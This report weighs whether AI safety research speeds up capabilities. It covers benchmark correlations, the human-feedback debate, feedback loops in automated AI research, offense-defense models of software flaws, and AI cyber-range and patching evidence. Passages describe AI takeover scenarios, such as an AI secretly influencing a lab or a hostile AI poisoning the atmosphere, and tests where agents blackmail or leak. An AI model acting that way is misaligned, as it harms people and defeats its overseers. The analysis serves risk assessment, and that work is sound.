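The results are less stable for AI agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Among models from 2024 and 2025, more capable agents completed more ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Capability was almost uncorrelated with resisting jailbreaks (+0.08). When Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the number of models, the correlation for blackmail and leaks shrank to −0.16 and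 the one for jailbreaks rose to +0.34, though neither change was large enough to rule out chance. Another of their correlations fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with twenty. Ren and colleagues tested only 26 chat models, so their correlations may also be unstable.

Two other benchmarks found little connection. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined to do dangerous things, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in people's lives, compared models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. In Google's Gemini family, capability gains of about 0.6 points came with gains of at most 0.11 points in avoiding harm. The "around half" estimate is therefore a poor guide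 to any particular safety test in 2026, and researchers have to check each one.

### Why a correlation doesn't measure spill-over

Rich schools may have both better exam results and better fire alarms, but installing a new alarm won't raise anyone's grades. In AI, computing power can be the common cause, as money is for the schools. Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used in training had a correlation of 81.6 percent with ETHICS scores and 83.1 percent with TruthfulQA scores. A developer with a larger budget can improve on both, even if work on one contributes nothing to the other.

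Even where there is a causal link, it may run from capability to safety, which is the wrong direction for a funder's purposes. A high correlation suggests that making models more capable will raise their safety scores. A funder estimating spill-over needs to know whether work on *safety* will make models more capable, which a ranking of finished models can't show. Wang and colleagues say of the patterns they found, "None of this is causal".

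The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across chat models, so a better score mostly reflected a more accurate model. But Ren and colleagues note that it may work well for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, whose accuracy stays about the same. A researcher could therefore improve that model's Brier score without making it more capable, despite the strong correlation across models.

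A low correlation doesn't show that a project will have little effect on general AI progress either. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated only weakly with general capability in 2024, but a company that invents a good defense may win customers who were too nervous to buy before, and spend the income on a bigger model. Researchers can learn more by training the same model with and without a technique and testing both versions, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. A funder would also need to find out whether general AI developers are likely to adopt the technique and how soon they would have found it themselves.

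### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known argument about spill-over concerns training language models on human feedback. People choose the better of two answers. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. This makes the language model more likely to do what its users want, which is useful both for safety and for selling subscriptions.

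Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training models on human preferences is largely capability work. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy them on a wide range of tasks can amount to making it smarter. Companies already used feedback in search, advertising and translation for obvious commercial reasons. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather have researchers teach models lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, than preferences about summaries and computer code.

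The correlations seem to support them. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues use to measure alignment with human preferences, tracked general capability about as closely as capability benchmarks track one another. *PropensityBench* even uses the Arena's ratings as its measure of general capability. This is evidence about what the tests measure, but it doesn't show how much feedback training improved the models or hastened their arrival.

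Some argue that pointing a system in the right direction is a separate problem from making it powerful. A capable system may do exactly what someone asked for and not what they meant. If its goal mentions only some of the things people care about, it may push the others to extremes. A model may also remain competent in an unfamiliar situation while pursuing the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues list these arguments, along with opposing ones, as "dubious intuitive arguments". Hendrycks, a critic of this view, wrote both lists.

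Critics point out that companies already relied on human feedback for search and translation. Defenders can reply that these companies would probably have tried it on language models before long, so safety researchers brought the commercial benefits forward by less than it first appears, perhaps by months. Even a speed-up of a few months may have mattered, though, if it set off a wave of investment.

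They argue more broadly that avoiding all safety work with spill-over would be a mistake. Hendrycks and Mazeika's minimum standard doesn't require this, because a method can make models more capable and still improve the balance between safety and capabilities. They also urge researchers to design safety features that reduce a model's performance less, so that developers will include more of them. Developers are most willing to adopt safety features that make a product better, and a ban on spill-over would exclude these. It would also mean that people who care less about safety develop the training methods companies use.

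Training models with human feedback was most likely safety work that also sped up commercial AI. Its supporters argue more convincingly that safety researchers should sometimes do such work, but that doesn't show that the benefits of this particular work outweighed its downsides. The safety benefits were also uneven. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5 percent higher on average in chat models than in base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants. That training includes more than human feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

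### Automated AI research

A tool that automates AI research is meant to speed up general AI progress, which is only a side effect of most other tools. It could bring forward almost every other capability, including dangerous ones, and leave less time to install defenses. It could also help improve the next version of itself, and the risk depends heavily on how strong this feedback is. Because of these spill-over effects, it is the hardest capability to justify speeding up.

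Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this feedback. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of human researchers and computing power stops growing. It happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1 percent of growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1 percent.
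- The response of research to AI is how much more productive research becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
- The response of AI to research is how strongly better algorithms raise capability. On the scale they use, it is about 6.5.

The first and last of these give 6.5, so the response of research to AI must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point, for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the response has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, but they see ample evidence that the response has been rising.

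A feedback loop below the threshold still amplifies progress. At 9 percent per point, the three numbers multiply to about 0.6. Suppose that hype permanently raises research effort by 1 percent. Without feedback, algorithmic efficiency would eventually be 1 percent higher. With feedback, the 1 percent leads to another 0.6 percent, which leads to another 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 percent. At 12 percent per point, the total would be about 4.5 percent. In this simplified illustration, feedback greatly increases the effect of spill-over that adds lasting research effort, even before any self-sustaining acceleration begins.

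The gap between 9 and 15 percent is also less reassuring than it looks. The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process of building a model. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which AI has already passed. Other evidence would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort is achieving less.

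Direct evidence on productivity is weak, though it points the same way. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview gives a self-reported figure of roughly 4 times. Favaro and Clark, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, report that the amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But engineers can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and an eightfold increase in code doesn't imply an eightfold increase in progress. Cunningham and colleagues find the upward trend clear but the size of the reported gains hard to interpret.

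Bottlenecks could limit the acceleration. If two steps in training a model use equal amounts of computing power, and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, the total falls by only half. Researchers also have to wait for experiments. According to an estimate for 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments, and only 10 percent to the final training of its models. Such limits may produce what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls at the step that AI can't improve.

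Even a limited acceleration could change the order in which capabilities arrive. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding. An attempt to break into a computer is fairly easy to check because it either works or fails, while it can take years to find out whether advice on a difficult policy was any good. Faster AI research might therefore speed up the development of tools for attackers more than it speeds up good advice about how to deal with them.

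## How the balance of benefit and harm changes with capability level

Even if attackers and defenders get the same AI tool on the same day, it may help one side more than the other, and which side it helps more can change as the tool improves. A system that finds a few of the flaws in a hospital's software could help thieves more than the hospital, while a much better version might let the hospital find and fix every flaw. A funder therefore needs to know how good a capability is now and how good the next improvement would make it.

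### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance can change when both sides invest more. Some earlier definitions treated it as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, $6 million should just defeat $2 million. But a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an army can walk around the end of the shorter one. France didn't extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly to save money, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

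Their model of cyberattacks concerns zero days, which are software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. A system contains *N* flaws. The attacker makes an effort *A* to find them, and the defender, meaning everyone who wants them patched, makes an effort *D*. The units are chosen so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker gains a zero day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed.

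Nobody can find more than *N* flaws, so the attacker finds min(*N*, *A*) of them and the defender finds min(*N*, *D*). The share that the defender has missed is (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*. If the two sides search independently, the defender will on average have missed the same share of the attacker's discoveries. The attacker can therefore expect this many zero days:

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

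For a system with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both efforts equal *x*, the count is *x*(1 − *x*/*N*), which rises until each side has found half of the flaws and then falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low effort, the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds (*gap exploitation*). At high effort, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so few gaps remain (*defensive saturation*).

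The effort an attack requires follows the same pattern. When the defender's effort is 2 units, the attacker needs 1.25 units, or 63 percent as much, to expect one zero day. When the defender's effort is 5, the attacker needs only 40 percent as much. At 9, the attacker needs more effort than the defender, and above 9 no amount of effort is enough.

Defensive work can still help. If both sides start at level 2 and only the defender moves up to level 3, the expected count falls from 1.6 to 1.4. It rises to 2.1 only if the attacker moves up as well. A capability can therefore be worth speeding up at a level that favors attackers, provided that only defenders get it.

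The model also helps explain Eric Rescorla's older argument that finding flaws does little good because attackers are unlikely to rediscover the ones defenders find. In a program with 1,000 flaws where each side finds 10, the defender's work makes only about 1 percent of the attacker's discoveries useless. If each side finds 900, that share rises to 90 percent. Rescorla's argument may therefore hold for software in which defenders have found few of the flaws, but not for software they have searched thoroughly.

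Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better search tool as an increase in both sides' effort, so the effort column can also stand for capability level. Going from level 2 to level 3 helps attackers, while going from 8 to 9 helps defenders, cutting the count from 1.6 to 0.9. But better tools can also introduce new kinds of conflict or change how an existing kind works, and the model doesn't cover either.

### When the pattern should appear

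A model of ground invasion gives the same result. The attacker can strike at any of ten points on a front, needs twice the defender's local strength to break through, and can fit at most one unit of troops at each point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has 2 units, 1.2 units break through. If each has 4, only 0.8 break through, and if each has 5, none do.

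Garfinkel and Dafoe drew four general conditions from the two models. Together they are enough to produce the pattern, though it might also appear without all of them:

- *Local defense superiority*: the attacker gains almost nothing at a point that the defender covers fully.
- *Defensive saturation*: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
- *Gap exploitation*: at some lower level of investment, the attacker probably has much better coverage of at least one point.
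- *Aggregative success*: the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at one point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, and half the missiles that get past hit the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. Growth on both sides favors the attacker at every level, unless the ship can surround itself with a virtual wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They consider saturation more plausible, though far from certain, for swarms of defensive drones, which could coordinate, hover and fight several attackers in turn.

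They left attacks with pathogens to future work, so we shouldn't assume that biology has a defensive phase just because software may have one. Biology may not, because even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped design (*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023).

### Relaxing the assumptions

The cyberattack model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that no new flaws appear, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to their assumptions, such as allowing for diminishing returns, did not change the basic mechanism. But these changes can make the dangerous phase longer or worse.

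The defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. If each side makes an effort of 5, and half of its discoveries always match the other side's while the rest are independent, the attacker can expect about 1.7 zero days instead of 2.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that highly optimized tools would agree with one another more than human testers do, which might even cancel out the attacker's early advantage. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) raises the opposite possibility, that AI's randomness will lead attackers and defenders to different flaws in the same system. The model already starts from independent searches, so attackers would do better than the table suggests only if their discoveries overlapped with the defenders' less than chance would predict, perhaps because they deliberately searched where defenders don't.

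Diminishing returns delay the defensive phase. If each unit of effort finds a tenth of the remaining flaws, the attacker's count still peaks at 2.5, but at an effort of about 6.6 instead of 5. It then falls to 2.3 at an effort of 10 and 1.1 at 20, but never reaches zero.

New flaws also help the attacker, and they can prevent the defensive phase altogether. If the number of flaws grows in proportion to effort, the defender never gets closer to finding them all. With 10 flaws and an effort of 5 on each side, the attacker can expect to have 2.5 zero days. With 20 flaws and an effort of 10, the attacker can expect 5. Andrew Lohn points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that AI could speed up software development and so give attackers more to attack. It may also help developers write safer programs, so the net effect is uncertain. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect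 the long run to favor defense decisively only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

### Why repair matters more than discovery

A flaw stops being a zero day when the defender finds it, but it remains dangerous until somebody fixes it. The model treats these two events as one. To separate them, suppose that defenders fix only a share *p* of the flaws they find, and that attackers can use any flaw they know about that is still open. With equal effort *x* on both sides, the attacker's expected count is *x*(1 − *px*/*N*) for efforts up to *N*. The shares in this table are invented for illustration, again with ten flaws:

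| Share of found flaws that defenders fix | Effort 2 | Effort 5 | Effort 8 | Effort 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |

If defenders fix 80 percent of the flaws they find, the number of usable flaws peaks at about 3.1, at an effort of 6.25, and is still 2 when both sides know about every flaw. If they fix half or less, the number never falls. The peak comes at an effort of *N*/(2*p*), where *N* is the total number of flaws and *p* is the share defenders fix, so at these lower shares both sides run out of flaws to find before the number can start falling. Real defenders would do somewhat better than this at any given share, since they can fix the most dangerous flaws first.

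However, the share is unlikely to stay constant as discovery speeds up. If a hospital can repair only four flaws no matter how many it knows about, the attacker's count rises from 2.4 at an effort of 4 to 6 at an effort of 10. Beyond an effort of 4, better discovery tools on both sides help only the attacker.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, simulated an organization with 260 connected systems, a steady supply of new flaws and a limited capacity to repair them. In the simulation, once findings arrive faster than staff can handle them, the backlog grows and staff get worse at telling urgent flaws from trivial ones. In one set of runs, AI made discovery eight times faster in a network with a few heavily connected hubs. The risk score was 0.66 with doubled repair capacity, 0.83 with systems separated so that break-ins spread less easily, and 0.62 with both. Faster repair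 therefore lowered risk more than separation did in these runs, although the paper's abstract suggests that separation can do more in this sort of network. The data are synthetic, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't measure its size.

A patch fixes a flaw only once users install it. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, from Georgetown University's CSET, models a world where software writes both attacks and patches instantly. After a hundred days, 30 percent more systems would be exposed than under present conditions. Making installation five times faster, by contrast, would cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about a quarter. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains that delay is dangerous because once a developer releases a patch and discloses the flaw, attackers can target everyone who hasn't yet installed it. Hospitals and public utilities are often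 slow to install patches because doing so disrupts their work.

The bottleneck can be finding flaws rather than fixing them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers whose activity grows over time, and finds that the number of attacks stays limited only if that activity grows more slowly than both the rate of discovery and the rate of patching. In its numerical example, AI speeds up patching so much that discovery becomes the bottleneck, and the number of attacks then grows without bound. At present, though, discovery seems to be ahead of patching. According to Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions*, AI models released since April 2026 have made it much faster to find flaws but not to fix them.

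Whether the defensive phase arrives therefore depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. A funder who wants to bring that phase closer should probably pay for tools that test and install patches before another tool that finds flaws. Large organizations delay updates for fear of breaking something. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, suggests that AI could test each patch on a simulated copy of the system. It predicts that defenders will gain the advantage if this shortens the delay enough.

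If repair does keep up, it may be better to pass through the dangerous levels quickly. Suppose that defenders fix everything they find and that the capability level rises by one unit a year, from 0 to 10. The attacker's zero days then add up to about 16.7 flaw-years of exposure over the ten years. At two units a year, the total is 8.3. But the faster pace also gives repair teams half as long to prepare, and if they end up fixing less than half of what they find, the dangerous phase never ends.

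### Safety tax dynamics

The danger from AI systems pursuing goals their developers never intended may, like the danger from software flaws, be greatest at intermediate capability levels. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) defines the "safety tax" as the amount people have to invest in safety to stay safe while building systems of a given power. He expects it to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, that is, somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning.

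He thinks the existential danger is low while AI is about as capable as people. Such a system would struggle to build a power base or to run a secret AI laboratory, which would take enormous computing power. It might try to influence a leading laboratory from the inside, but the staff would be looking for this, and they control the buildings and the machines.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to fall again before AI becomes strongly superintelligent. By then, moderately superintelligent systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of how to supervise smarter ones, and developers will have had a lot of practice. He also thinks it must be possible to build a mind that does useful and safe thinking by design and needs little supervision, even if the first safe systems need a great deal.

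At intermediate capability levels, AI may automate some kinds of research long before others. It may automate capability research before safety research, because capability results are easier to score. Safety research may also need something like good philosophical judgment, which capability research can probably do without. A large gap between the two is most likely at these intermediate levels, because no field can get too far ahead while people do most of the work, and strongly superintelligent systems could probably automate every field.

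AI also differs from most dangerous technologies because early versions change how hard it is to deal with later ones. AI that automates safety research lowers the safety tax, the extra investment needed to make AI safe. AI might also help rivals reach agreements, which would make a high tax easier to meet. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommends speeding up these applications and laying political groundwork before the safety tax peaks, while continuing safety work on the systems that come first.

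He says he isn't very confident in any of this, and he gives no numbers. The expected fall is the least certain part, because it applies to a world that has already survived the peak, and a new way of building AI could make much of the earlier practice obsolete. In the comments, Will Aldred questioned whether superintelligent systems would have the necessary judgment. Even if they were trying to do what their developers wanted, he saw a 30 or 40 percent chance that they would be philosophically competent without special effort. One of his reasons was that OpenAI's o1 model had improved much more on problems with clear right answers than on those without.

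Cotton-Barratt replied that his argument needs only a weak kind of competence. Systems must be able to reason about questions that have factual answers nobody can yet check, such as whether a proposed AI system would do something that well-informed people would find terrible. Developers could train for this by testing systems on simpler questions whose answers they already know. It is hard to know in advance whether success on those questions would carry over to the ones that matter.

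### Does the balance ever change much?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that AI will shift the balance between attack and defense much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't overrun the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable increase in biological attacks. The share of the world's people who die in war each year has varied enormously since 1400 but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies have replaced swords and horses with tanks and aircraft. Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. Hackers need secure computers too, so a technology that makes either attack or defense easier may leave the balance roughly unchanged.

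Others add that defenders adapt. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy will buy any countermeasure that costs less than the ships it saves.

In his reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe agrees that people are often careless about the concept of an offense-defense balance, but argues that deaths in war don't measure it. According to the theory, wars are more frequent when attacking is easy and longer when defending is easy, and either can kill a great many people. The First World War, for example, was notoriously favorable to defenders and very deadly.

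Commenters on Tabarrok's post pointed out that the balance can change without any change in the number of attacks. A few centuries ago, one expert had a decent chance of breaking a secret code. In the Second World War it took elite teams, and now anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break. The main effect of this huge shift toward defense was that people began to bank and shop online. Without it, they would have kept their valuables off the internet, and the internet might look about as safe as it does today.

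O'Keefe also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough. A conquered people is not helped if its conqueror loses the advantage a century later. A hostile AI system also might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. If it poisoned the atmosphere, for example, people would need sealed shelters to survive, but machines that no longer depended on human labor would hardly be affected.

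Tabarrok's evidence counts against a permanent shift toward attackers, but it has little bearing on predictions of a temporary one. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the attacker's count is the same at level 8 as at level 2, so someone who compared only those two levels would see no change. A funder deciding whether to bring a tool forward by six months needs to know what happens at the levels in between. Long-run history is also hard to interpret because offense-defense theory has had few good tests. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, first drafted in 1997, James Fearon complains that scholars took most of their hypotheses about offensive advantage from the First World War and then used the same war as their main test.

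### Whose balance?

Some critics argue that there is no such thing as *the* offense-defense balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe largely agree, since the balance as they define it depends on the attacker's objective, even when the actors and kind of conflict stay the same. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) adds that a single AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. The system's raw capability is only one of the six factors the paper lists as influencing which side benefits. The others are who can use the system, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the society around it.

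The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the balance in cybersecurity depends partly on choices about access, research funding and standards. Hospitals and power companies hesitate to adopt AI tools when there is no standard way to check their quality, but this doesn't deter criminals. A funder could help defenders by paying for those quality checks, without making any model more capable.

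A shift toward defense isn't always an improvement either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, finds that they are best off when defense has a large advantage and worst off when offense has a moderate one. With a moderate offensive advantage, states need expensive arsenals to keep the peace, and the wars that break out are large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and cheaper. Defensive technology that only reduces a very large offensive advantage to a moderate one could therefore leave both states worse off. It isn't clear that this applies to criminals and hospitals, which don't deter each other with arsenals.

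Because there is no single balance, a funder's decision is harder when a tool's users differ in how well they can repair their systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning to organizations with outdated technology and few security staff. In the repair illustration, suppose a bank fixes 90 percent of the flaws it finds and a small clinic fixes 40 percent. When the tools on both sides improve from level 5 to level 10, the number of flaws attackers can use falls from about 2.8 to 1 at the bank but rises from 4 to 6 at the clinic. A funder looking only at the bank would speed up the tools, while one looking only at the clinic would hold them back until the clinic could repair its systems faster.

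## Testing the method on cybersecurity and biology

A funder needs measurements to know whether most organizations are more like the bank, which repairs nearly all the flaws it finds, or the clinic, which doesn't. There are now many such measurements in cybersecurity but fewer in biology, partly because a biology experiment takes a laboratory and weeks of volunteers' time, and partly because nobody can responsibly test the most dangerous tasks.

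### How well AI attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the longest series of results. It gives models small, self-contained tasks that involve finding and exploiting a weakness, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes an expert 16 minutes.

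In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, as its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. That spring, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did better than either trend predicted.

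The estimates are least certain for the newest models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI couldn't tell how long tasks could get before the model began to fail. AISI also limited how much text the models could process on each task, which keeps the results comparable over time but understates what recent models can do. The trend before Mythos Preview looks fairly solid, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

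Real attacks require many steps in a row, so AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI thinks it would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts a month later, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

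Ten attempts are too few to rank models that perform at similar levels. If two models each had a 45 percent chance of success on every attempt, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The bigger problem is that nobody defends this network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no route planted for the attacker. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

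| Range | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI excluded one other GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated equipment problem had cut short. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

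These results have limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the test is better evidence of what they can do inside a network than of how they would get in. On the other hand, AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide would improve the results.

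Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on defense, thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes. But the NCSC doesn't regard the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

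### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, before AISI published the Zero Energy results. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

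Zero Energy comes close to the second condition. The models received only an objective, then formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. Evidence for the first condition is weaker. The security company Irregular found in tests that GPT-6 Astra could consistently discover and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports no successful attacks on fully hardened ones.

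Part of the disagreement is over the word "hardened", which can describe a network with good controls but one missing protection, or one with no missing protections. The rating seems reasonable as a precaution, because meeting one condition is enough for it and waiting for proof on real critical systems would mean waiting until damage had been done.

The rating describes what an attacker could do with the model, but someone deciding what to speed up also needs to know what defenders could do with it and how soon attackers would have had something similar anyway.

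### What defenders have found and fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing. About 50 partners, including companies whose software much of the internet depends on, searched their own code. Within a month, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier model.

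Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of what happens to the flaws, and on November 2 it stood like this:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
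| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. These include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside check, sometimes because maintainers asked for them, so some may be false alarms. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers. Anthropic says reviewing flaws is the slowest step in sending reports.

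The share of reported flaws that have been fixed has risen since the spring, but the backlog has grown. The security company Tuskira studied the program's first nine weeks, when Anthropic reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers visibly fixed about 6 percent of them. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) puts the pace at about 25 reports and 1.5 repairs a day. If Tuskira's figures describe late May, there were about 21 reports and just over 3 repairs a day from then to November. The repair rate had roughly doubled, yet the number of reported flaws without a known fix rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

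Some of these flaws were too recent for anyone to have fixed, and maintainers sometimes release fixes without announcing them. But there are also too few people to do the work. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

Organizations that control their own code do much better. Anthropic says its customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to go through volunteers. In Britain, two government pilots used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in public systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI reports that its engineers spent two weeks looking for mistakes in a test version of their research platform and fixed several, including one that would have let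 an attacker impersonate other users.

Outsiders have criticized Anthropic's figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that developers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Three months later, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, went through Anthropic's records. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he reported that the dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws but the detailed ledger listed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

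These objections are good reasons to distrust the early totals of "serious" flaws, especially since Anthropic sells the model that found them. But they don't make the repair problem look any smaller. Garrity considers AI very useful for finding flaws, and he counts fewer repairs than Anthropic does.

### How long a repair takes

Published repair times range from two weeks to a year, mostly because they are measured between different start and end points. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But by then maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them. The two-week average leaves out flaws that hadn't been patched yet, so the eventual average is likely to be much longer.

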